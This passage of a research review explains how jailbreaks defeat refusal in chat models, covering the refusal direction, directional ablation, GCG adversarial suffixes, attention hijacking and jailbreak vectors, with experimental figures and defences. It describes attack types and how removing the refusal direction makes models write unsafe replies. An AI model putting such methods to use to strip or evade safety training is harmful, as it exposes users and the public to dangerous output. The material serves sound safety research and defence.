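# Refusal-direction analyses of why jailbreaks succeed in language models

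## Refusal, jailbreaks and the refusal direction

A chat model is a large language model (a program that predicts text) that its developer has trained further to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers first tried to explain jailbreaks by comparing the prompts that succeeded with those that failed. More recently, they have studied the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. This work builds on a 2024 finding that refusal in many chat models depends heavily on one direction in the space of internal states, called the refusal direction. For any jailbreak, researchers can measure how the model's internal state changes along this direction.

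### How models learn to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it replies. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used an open recipe with the usual steps. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and included three public safety datasets among the examples. They then used direct preference optimisation, in which the model sees two replies to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Many developers instead use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns people's preferences and scores the replies.

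The safety part of this training can be small. RealSafe-R1-7B, a model studied in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), learned to refuse from about 15,000 examples. About 10,000 were plain harmful requests, and the rest were jailbreak prompts. All these methods act on prompts and replies, and none specifies which internal computation should produce a refusal.

### Jailbreaks and the behavioural account

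An adversarial suffix is a short, usually meaningless string that jailbreaks a model when an attacker appends it to a request. Attackers find these strings by automated search, most often with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Other jailbreaks use readable text. In role-play prompts, the attacker tells the model to answer as a character without rules. With style rules, the attacker forbids the wording of a typical refusal or requires a format that doesn't suit one. In disguised requests, the attacker hides the harmful content by encoding it, translating it or changing its vocabulary.

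Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a model may follow a style rule because it looks harmless, even though the rule makes the usual opening of a refusal unlikely. Once the reply has begun as an answer, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse.

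Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading models of early 2023. For each of 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety testing, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against each model. GPT-4 answered a quarter of the prompts when given one set of style rules, and none when the rules were inverted to encourage apology. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in a standard text encoding, whereas GPT-4 understood them and answered some, so its greater ability also made it vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. Targeted training did not solve it either, since Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack but other attacks still worked on it.

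This account describes the conditions under which refusal fails but does not establish the mechanism. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' internals and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

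A later experiment suggests that training data cannot fully explain why jailbreaks succeed. Chang and colleagues built 150 models of one billion parameters each and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models that shared a pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. For two models with the same pretraining data and safety training but different random seeds in pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. Mismatched generalisation explains jailbreaks by what the training data cover, but the weaknesses changed even when the data did not, so part of the explanation must lie in what each network happened to learn.

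### Inside a transformer

Chat models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A token's vector at a given point in the network is called its activation. Each layer of the network in turn adds its output to these vectors, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream.

In every layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to a later one, weighted by how much each head attends to each earlier token. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

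A chat template uses fixed tokens to mark where the user's request ends and the model's reply begins. The ones between the request and the reply are called post-instruction tokens. They have no content of their own, but attention heads can move the content of the request into them, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of them. This makes them a sensible place to look for a decision to refuse.

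### Extracting the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. For each combination of layer and token position they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions, averaged them over the harmless ones, and subtracted:

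r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Each layer and post-instruction token position gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions would have 160. Arditi and colleagues tried every candidate on a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the single vector that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, provided it changed little else. A model's refusal direction therefore comes from one layer and one token position.

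Three formulas recur in this research. Let r̂ be the vector r rescaled to length 1, and let x be an activation. The projection measures how much of x lies along the direction:

projection = x · r̂

Cosine similarity compares orientation alone, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignores the length of both vectors:

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

Directional ablation subtracts the part of x that lies along the direction:

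x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

An invented two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands of dimensions. The refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is x = (5, 5). The projection of x onto r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and their cosine similarity is 7 / 7.07, or about 0.99. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part of x at right angles to r̂. Its projection onto r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

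### The causal tests

A difference between two averages is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects the models' behavior, Arditi and colleagues intervened on it in 13 open-weight chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

In the first test, they ablated the direction at every layer and token position while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests, but ablation lowered the refusal rates and the models wrote unsafe replies. In the second test, they added r to the activations at the layer it came from and gave the models 100 harmless requests. Models that normally answered such requests now refused. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be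 dangerous. Adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, is called steering.

Ablation is fairly specific to refusal. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests of ability to check whether it had damaged the models. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points, but its questions cover misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

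Two limits apply. The name "refusal direction" describes an effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the meaning of the direction is unclear: it could stand for "harm" or "danger". (Harm and refusal do seem to have separate internal features, the first feeding the second, as Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*.)

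The other limit is that Llama-2 models often still withhold harmful answers after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but "necessary" is too strong for these models. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% of 159 harmful requests under its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without the system prompt, it complied with 79.9%. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which complied with 79.2% of requests with it and 74.8% without it. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its wording did not account for the whole gap.

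### One direction or several

Averaging gives only one vector for each layer and position, so it could not have revealed a second direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals, ablating it stopped them, and replies to harmless requests stayed the same. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures, with no negative weights, of several vectors at right angles to one another. The cones had up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions increased.

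Finding several refusal directions does not necessarily mean that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Removing one direction at a single layer leaves the projection onto a perpendicular direction unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute on the altered activations. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine similarity between the other direction and the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

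This is good evidence against a single direction, but it has limitations. Each additional independent direction had a weaker effect than those before it. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated by steering with the original direction. This may have kept the new directions close to the original. They showed that input text can suppress one of the new directions, but it is less certain how much the others matter when a model refuses an ordinary request.

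In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse in the same way when their reasons for refusing differ. They extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unanswerable questions, requests that presuppose a human body, and harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, as if all 11 controlled a single variable. This result calls for some caution because many of the reported figures come from steering so strong that the model refused nearly everything, which would make any two directions appear to have the same effect.

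Ablation distinguished the directions more clearly. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating a direction from any single category undid at most 14.1% of refusals in a pool of harmful prompts, whereas ablating a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81.1%. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all refusals share, with specialised features around it. That would largely reconcile the earlier results. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four datasets, and averaging over that mixture may have captured mainly the shared core.

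The specialised features seem to govern how a model refuses. Some directions made models claim confusion, while others made them cite the law. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports related evidence from the same Gemma model. Ablating one group of components at a late layer cut outright refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, and most of the other replies were deflections.

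### Where refusal sits in the network

A refusal direction extracted from one layer may originate in earlier layers. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, traced which earlier parts of the network produce it. They removed the direction from the output of individual attention and MLP components in four models, and looked for a small set that reproduced the full effect. Between 28% and 48% of the components retained 88% to 101% of the effect. These components span several layers, so refusal is spread across part of the network. Attention components made the largest individual contributions.

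Zong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They transplanted weights from safety-trained models into matching models that lacked the training, and tested the hybrids on 30 prompts per benchmark. The hybrid with MLP weights from RealSafe-R1-7B refused 19, 17 and 27 harmful prompts on three benchmarks, while the hybrid with its attention weights refused only 5, 2 and 10. Layers 8 to 11 mattered most in both model pairs they studied. However, Siu and colleagues identified the components that write the refusal direction when a finished model reads a harmful request, whereas Zong and colleagues identified the weights that carry refusal from one model to another. Attention could bring in the harmful content while retrained MLPs turn it into a refusal, though neither study tested that combination.

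The components that produce refusal are also partly redundant. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, ablating only the components outside the chosen set had almost no effect in two of the models, but in Qwen3-4B it produced an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an answer) of 34.6%. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods of choosing neurons to edit shared only 3% to 6% of their top choices, yet both sets of edits installed refusal.

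Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) observed this redundancy in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They compiled 110 features of Llama-3.1-8B whose joint ablation made the model answer 70% of 861 harmful prompts, but 77 of these features had been inactive on the prompts for which they seemed critical. When the researchers left those 77 out of the ablation, the model answered only 372 prompts (43%). The most likely explanation is that suppressing the active features activates the inactive ones, which then sustain the refusal. An experiment that records only which features are active during a normal refusal would miss them.

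## How an adversarial suffix suppresses refusal

If refusal depends on one direction in a model's activations, a suffix that prevents refusal should lower the activations along that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, their smallest model. They found the expected drop and traced it to a change in what a few attention heads attend to. Later studies tested this explanation on thousands of suffixes and several other models, and some intervened on the attention or the activations.

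### The suffix experiment

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, since any extra text at the end of a prompt might affect the model. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison. In every run, they recorded the last token's activation at each layer before the reply and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

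The similarity was high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of the harmless requests. Along the refusal direction, a harmful request now looked much like a harmless one. (Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness, which may be a different direction.)

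Yeo and colleagues found a similar drop with readable suffixes that reframed the request. These suffixes reduced the activation of refusal features by 72% in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Llama-3.1-8B. In one Gemma example, a single framing word caused much of the reduction.

### Why moved attention lowers the signal

Arditi and colleagues used direct feature attribution to find the source of the drop. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, so its projection onto the refusal direction is the sum of their projections. Projecting one component's output onto the direction therefore gives its direct contribution. The method does not count indirect effects, such as an attention head changing a later layer's output.

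The researchers selected the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less to it than they did with no suffix or a random one. From the last token, the heads normally attend mostly to the request, but with the adversarial suffix, much of that attention moved to the suffix.

The arithmetic of attention explains how the two changes are connected. A head's contribution to the refusal direction is a weighted sum over the tokens it can attend to:

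contribution = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and wᵢ is how much that token would write to the direction if it had all of the head's attention. The weights sum to one, so extra weight on the suffix must come from other tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the request would write 8 and everything else 0. With a weight of 0.75 on the request, the head contributes 0.75 × 8 = 6. If that weight falls to 0.15, the head contributes only 1.2.

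The figure of 8 stays fixed in this example because a token's activation in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the suffix comes after the request. Adding a suffix can therefore change how much attention the request's tokens get, but not what they would write through a given head. The example assumes the suffix's own tokens write zero, but in a real model their contribution could be positive or negative.

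Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that this analysis covers "a single model and a single adversarial example" and does not fully explain how suffixes work. It is also observational, since they did not test whether refusals returned when they restored attention to the request. The lost attention could therefore be a side effect of whatever caused the jailbreak.

The loss of attention, at least, also occurs in models other than Qwen 1.8B. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attention head, they divided the attention the request received during the attack by the attention it received without a suffix. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. Any added text draws some attention away from the request, but optimising the suffix caused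 most of this loss.

Hu and colleagues averaged over all heads and did not separately examine those that write to the refusal direction. They also built a defence that concentrates each head's attention on fewer tokens, which made jailbreaks less successful. They acknowledge that it could work either by returning attention to the request or by fixing it on the suffix, so that the model no longer responds to the request. The defence's success is therefore not clear evidence that returning attention to the request restores refusal.

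### Blocking the path from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran a more direct causal test. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimised against a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%, whereas Yeo and colleagues had found GCG ineffective on this model.

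The researchers sampled 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked selected groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix at every layer. Blocking the post-instruction tokens consistently made the jailbreaks fail, while blocking the opening words of the reply did so only occasionally.

GCG searches for suffixes that make the model begin with an affirmative phrase. To check whether the block only prevented that beginning, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with an affirmative opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking the same flow still defeated more than 60% of the jailbreaks, so the suffix must do more than supply the first few words.

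They then tried the reverse, using activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run with those from another. They assembled 300 pairs of prompts with the same request but different suffixes, one that had succeeded and one that had failed. In the failed run, they replaced the attention outputs at the post-instruction tokens with those from the successful run. Most of these runs then produced a jailbreak, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Extending the replacement a few tokens into the reply raised the success rate slightly.

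The two tests show that most of the suffix's effect passes through the post-instruction tokens. They don't show whether the effect comes from the request losing attention or from what the suffix adds to the attention output. Blocking attention to the suffix raises the weights on the remaining tokens, since the weights must still sum to one, so it removes the suffix's contribution and strengthens the request's at the same time. Patching leaves the same ambiguity because it replaces the whole attention output.

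### Measuring how far a suffix dominates

Attention weights alone don't reveal how much a group of tokens contributes, since a token can have a large weight and write very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score that includes both. Let y be the total attention output at the last post-instruction token in one layer, and let y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T:

dominance of T = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖²

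The dominance scores of all the tokens in the prompt sum to one. In an invented example, the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, 1), so y is (4, 2) and ‖y‖² is 20. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.7, and the rest of the prompt scores 0.3.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions and hand-written jailbreaks on 30 harmful requests. In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of suffix. The request's dominance was also much lower in successful GCG jailbreaks. The researchers call this pattern hijacking.

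Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation between a suffix's average dominance and the share of requests it jailbroke was 0.55 across 350 suffixes for Gemma2-2B (layer 20) and 0.62 across 100 suffixes for Qwen2.5-1.5B (layer 21). The pattern remained when the researchers measured dominance only on refused attempts, so it is not simply a by-product of success.

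These correlations are moderate and may be less certain than one would expect from the number of suffixes. The 1,200 Gemma suffixes came from only 300 runs of the search and include some from intermediate steps, so many are closely related.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence. For each prompt, they took the contributions from the user's text to the post-instruction tokens and reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. They tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the defence. The defence reduced the success rate to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point.

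This result bears on the ambiguity in the blocking test. The defence shrinks contributions after the model has computed the attention weights, so it does not directly return the lost weight to the request. Its success therefore suggests that the suffix's own contribution matters, and not only the attention it draws away. The evidence is indirect because later layers can still react to the change. The prompts also predate the defence, so the test doesn't cover suffixes that an attacker optimises against it.

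*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang et al., 2026) suggests one form that such a contribution could take. The study found that some attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B support refusal while others drive the model to continue the text, and that strengthening either group weakens the effect of the other. However, it examined a jailbreak that exploits continuation and left adversarial suffixes to future work.

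Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments support the part of Arditi and colleagues' account that concerns attention, but they don't confirm that hijacking stops refusals by lowering activation along the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not compare hijacking with that direction, and they left open the relation to earlier work on directions. The closest they came was to measure dominance along a direction that separates successful GCG prompts from failed ones, whereas the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

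### Predicting when a suffix transfers

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, did measure the refusal direction, and on a much larger scale. They studied when a suffix transfers, meaning that it works on a request it was not optimised for. For each of four models, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then paired each of these 10,000 suffixes with the 99 other requests, giving 990,000 pairs per model.

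The basic result of Arditi and colleagues held in all four models. The three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction, while the three least successful reduced it only slightly.

For the statistical analysis, Ball and colleagues measured three quantities. One was the request's projection onto the refusal direction before they added a suffix. Another was the suffix push, which is how far the suffix lowers that projection:

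push = (a · r) − (a′ · r)

Here r is the refusal direction, a is the activation without the suffix, and a′ is the activation with it. The last quantity was the size of the activation change perpendicular to r. They used logistic regressions to estimate how the odds of a jailbreak change with each quantity. The regressions also accounted for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger than others.

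| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, on its own | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push, with the other two | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Starting projection, with the other two | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Perpendicular change, with the other two | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by all three | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

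Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. For Qwen2.5-3B, a coefficient of 2.59 means that this rise multiplies the odds by e^2.59, or about 13. A pair with a 5% chance of success would then have a chance of about 41%.

A larger push predicted transfer in every model, both on its own and alongside the other quantities. In three of the models, requests that started further along the refusal direction were also harder to jailbreak. The perpendicular change had a smaller effect, which was positive in some models and negative in others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variance.

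A strong correlation with the push is unsurprising, because Ball and colleagues measured the push at the end of the prompt, in the layer where the refusal direction works best, which is already close to the model's decision. Nearly any suffix that prevents a refusal might produce a push there, however it works. The regression supports the idea that successful suffixes converge on this direction, but it doesn't show what in a suffix causes the push.

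Some results also weaken the account. On Llama-3.2-1B, the three quantities explained only 19% of the variance. When the regression added which request and suffix were in each pair, it explained 66%, so requests and suffixes differ in important ways that the three quantities don't capture.

Transfer between models gave mixed results. For suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B and tested on Qwen2.5-3B, the push again predicted success. When the models were swapped, no quantity had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes. If so, the result is better read as inconclusive than as contrary evidence.

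They also intervened on the starting projection by having Vicuna rephrase each request ten times, then compared the change in projection with the change in attack success. The correlations had the expected sign but were tiny, at −0.08 for Qwen2.5-3B and −0.18 for Llama-3.2-1B, which correspond to under 1% and about 3% of the variance. They are also hard to interpret, because some of the rephrasings recast the request as hypothetical, which could affect attack success other than through the projection.

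### Reversing the shift

Reversing the shift in activations gives stronger evidence that it matters. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories expressing a concept and its opposite, and subtracted the average activations to get a vector for each of 1,036 concepts. They then ran a faster variant of GCG and measured which concepts shifted most at the last token before the reply. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure.

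The researchers next steered the models against these shifts while the models answered. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful replies, the average for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering along random directions lowered it to 0.377, so some of the improvement came from disturbing the model in any direction, but most of it depended on which direction was chosen. The effect was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The steered models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests, so steering is unlikely to have simply made them refuse everything.

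These vectors may overlap with the refusal direction but are distinct from it. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a large projection onto one vector can come from a related, nearby direction. The experiment shows that changes in the activations before the reply help cause the jailbreak, but not how much of the effect comes from changes along the refusal direction.

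## Whether different kinds of jailbreak share one mechanism

Role-play prompts and meaningless suffixes can both stop a model from refusing, though they look very different. If they work by changing the same thing inside the model, one defence might stop many kinds of jailbreak, including new ones. Otherwise, developers may have to deal with each kind separately. Steering experiments suggest that different jailbreaks have partly similar effects on a model's activations, but it is harder to show that these effects share a cause.

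### Jailbreak vectors

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) combined 352 harmful requests with 26 types of jailbreak (25 in the 2024 preprint), including role-play, style rules, disguised requests and GCG suffixes. The main experiments used four chat models that jailbreaks often defeat: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

For each type, they recorded the activation at the last token of the user's instruction, once with the jailbreak and once without it. The average difference is the jailbreak vector for that type:

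v = mean of [activation (request with jailbreak) − activation (same request alone)]

They averaged over 282 requests, kept the other 70 for testing, and took the vectors from a middle layer. They built vectors only for jailbreak types that worked reasonably often, which left 12 to 14 types per model. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, so its content largely cancels out. The vector captures everything else the jailbreak changes, including features such as style that may be unrelated to refusal.

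In the preprint, the activations of jailbreak prompts clustered by type, so the models represented the types differently. But the vectors for different types pointed in partly the same direction. Their cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in the preprint, and the four models' average similarities ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 in the 2026 version.

Transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. To check for this, the researchers built one control vector from happy and sad statements and another from requests translated into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak. Both control vectors were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT 7B.

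The Italian control doesn't rule out that some of the similarity comes from the extra text that most of the effective jailbreaks put around the request, because a translation adds no such text. A vector built from the dataset's inverted style rules would have been a closer control. These rules encourage apologies and disclaimers, and they succeeded less than 5% of the time on all four models.

### Reversing one jailbreak with another's vector

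If two types of jailbreak work in the same way, undoing the effect of one should also stop the other. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested this on 20 successful prompts of each type, subtracting each jailbreak vector in turn at every token position while the model answered. They rescaled all the vectors to the same length and used a random vector of that length as a control. In a separate test, they added the vectors while the models answered the 70 held-out requests.

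| Attack success rate (%) | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before subtraction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Subtracting a jailbreak vector (average) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Subtracting a random vector | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |
| Adding a jailbreak vector (range over types) | 34–83 | 43–89 | 27–93 | 41–69 |
| Adding a random vector | 2.9 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 18.6 |

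Even the least effective vector reduced the average jailbreak success rate to 14%. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually produced a direct refusal, while subtracting a random vector sometimes only garbled the reply. The GCG vector comes from meaningless suffixes, yet it reversed every jailbreak in the sample, including the role-play prompts, in all three models for which the researchers built it.

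In three Llama models that resist most jailbreaks, the same subtraction reduced average jailbreak success to between 0% and 18%, compared with 57% to 85% when subtracting a random vector. The samples were small, with at most 50 successful prompts per model.

The effect depended on the layer. At layer 4 of Qwen, subtracting jailbreak vectors left jailbreak success rates of 63% to 74%, about the same as subtracting a random vector did (77%). Different jailbreaks may start with different features and converge by the middle layers, but steering is often weak in early layers, which could also explain the result.

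### The harmfulness signal

The researchers then looked for something the jailbreak vectors might have in common. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with as few changes as possible, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless questions from those for the harmful ones to get a harmfulness vector. In every model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed moderately away from this vector.

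When a model read a harmful request without a jailbreak, the similarity between its activations and the harmfulness vector rose sharply towards the end of the instruction. With a successful jailbreak, the similarity at that point was lower. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. A second harmfulness vector, averaged over all the tokens of the instruction, gave similar results, but with smaller drops in every model except MPT 7B.

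The size of the drop did not correspond to how often a jailbreak worked. The largest drops came from "distractors", which hides the request among unrelated tasks, and "poems", which places it in a list of writing exercises. On Vicuna 13B, "poems" succeeded only 33% of the time, while the role-play jailbreak "AIM" succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop. On Qwen, another role-play jailbreak, "evil_confidant", succeeded 96% of the time with a comparatively small drop.

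The way the researchers measured the drop may explain part of this puzzle. They averaged it over successful prompts only, while the success rates cover all attempts. A jailbreak type that rarely works could therefore still show a large drop. That might explain "poems", but it doesn't explain why "evil_confidant" succeeds so often with a small drop. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that the model may recognise the harm without refusing, or that its training to follow instructions may override its tendency to refuse. Both ideas come from the behavioural account of Wei and colleagues.

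To measure how much the harmfulness signal matters, the researchers removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the subtraction test. In three of the four models, subtracting the vectors became much less effective at blocking jailbreaks. The average jailbreak success rate after subtraction rose from 2.3% to 48.0% in Vicuna 13B, from 2.4% to 39.7% in Vicuna 7B and from 0.1% to 29.6% in Qwen. In MPT 7B, it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%.

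Removing the harmfulness direction only slightly changed how similar the jailbreak vectors were to each other. Most of the vectors' geometric similarity in the Vicuna and Qwen models therefore does not explain why they are so effective at restoring refusal. After the removal, the vectors still worked better than random ones, so the jailbreaks probably share some effect besides lowering the harmfulness signal. However, the researchers caution that a single direction may not capture all of a model's representation of harm, in which case some of it would have stayed in the vectors.

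### What the transfer shows

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery concluded that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. The transfer of vectors between jailbreak types is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a vector that pushes the model towards refusal could stop a jailbreak without reversing that jailbreak's own effect on the model.

Subtracting one jailbreak's vector can reverse another jailbreak even when the two work in unrelated ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is stronger than its pull towards answering, and a harmful request produces a signal of 5 and a pull of 2. Jailbreak A lowers the signal to 1, and jailbreak B raises the pull to 7. Written as changes in signal and pull, their vectors are (−4, 0) and (0, 5), which are at right angles. Subtracting A's vector from a prompt that uses B gives a signal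 of 9 and a pull of 7, so the model refuses. Subtracting B's vector from a prompt that uses A gives a signal of 1 and a pull of −3, so the model refuses again.

The real vectors are not at right angles to each other, and they lose much of their effect without the harmfulness direction. This is better evidence of a shared component than the transfer itself. But different mechanisms could produce the same component. Any prompt that leads a model to comply might make its middle-layer activations look less like those of a refused request, whatever the prompt did in earlier layers.

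Steering harmless prompts would help separate these possibilities. If subtracting a jailbreak vector also makes a model refuse harmless requests, the subtraction is raising refusal in general. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested only the harmfulness vector on harmless questions, and it caused refusals. Vicuna 13B, for example, declined to suggest online gardening communities.

For the jailbreak vectors, they checked only MMLU scores. These fell by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen, where steering had stopped almost every jailbreak. The lower scores could come from the model refusing these harmless questions or from general damage to the model.

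In the preprint, subtracting the Italian vector cut the success rate of other jailbreaks to about 36% in Vicuna 13B, 15% in Vicuna 7B and 4% in Qwen. Translating a request into Italian jailbroke Qwen less than 1% of the time, so the vector from a jailbreak that almost never worked stopped nearly all the ones that did. A vector can evidently reverse a jailbreak without containing the cause of its success.

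*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering models towards various behaviours could raise attack success by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, and attributed this to overlap with the directions that control refusal. According to *LLM-VA* (2026), existing steering methods that suppress jailbreaks also make models refuse more harmless requests. However, Scherbakov and colleagues' steered models refused almost no harmless requests, so this side effect isn't inevitable.

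### Evidence that types differ

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether the features behind successful jailbreaks are universal. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, collected 10,800 attempts, and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed based on the model's activation at the last token of the prompt.

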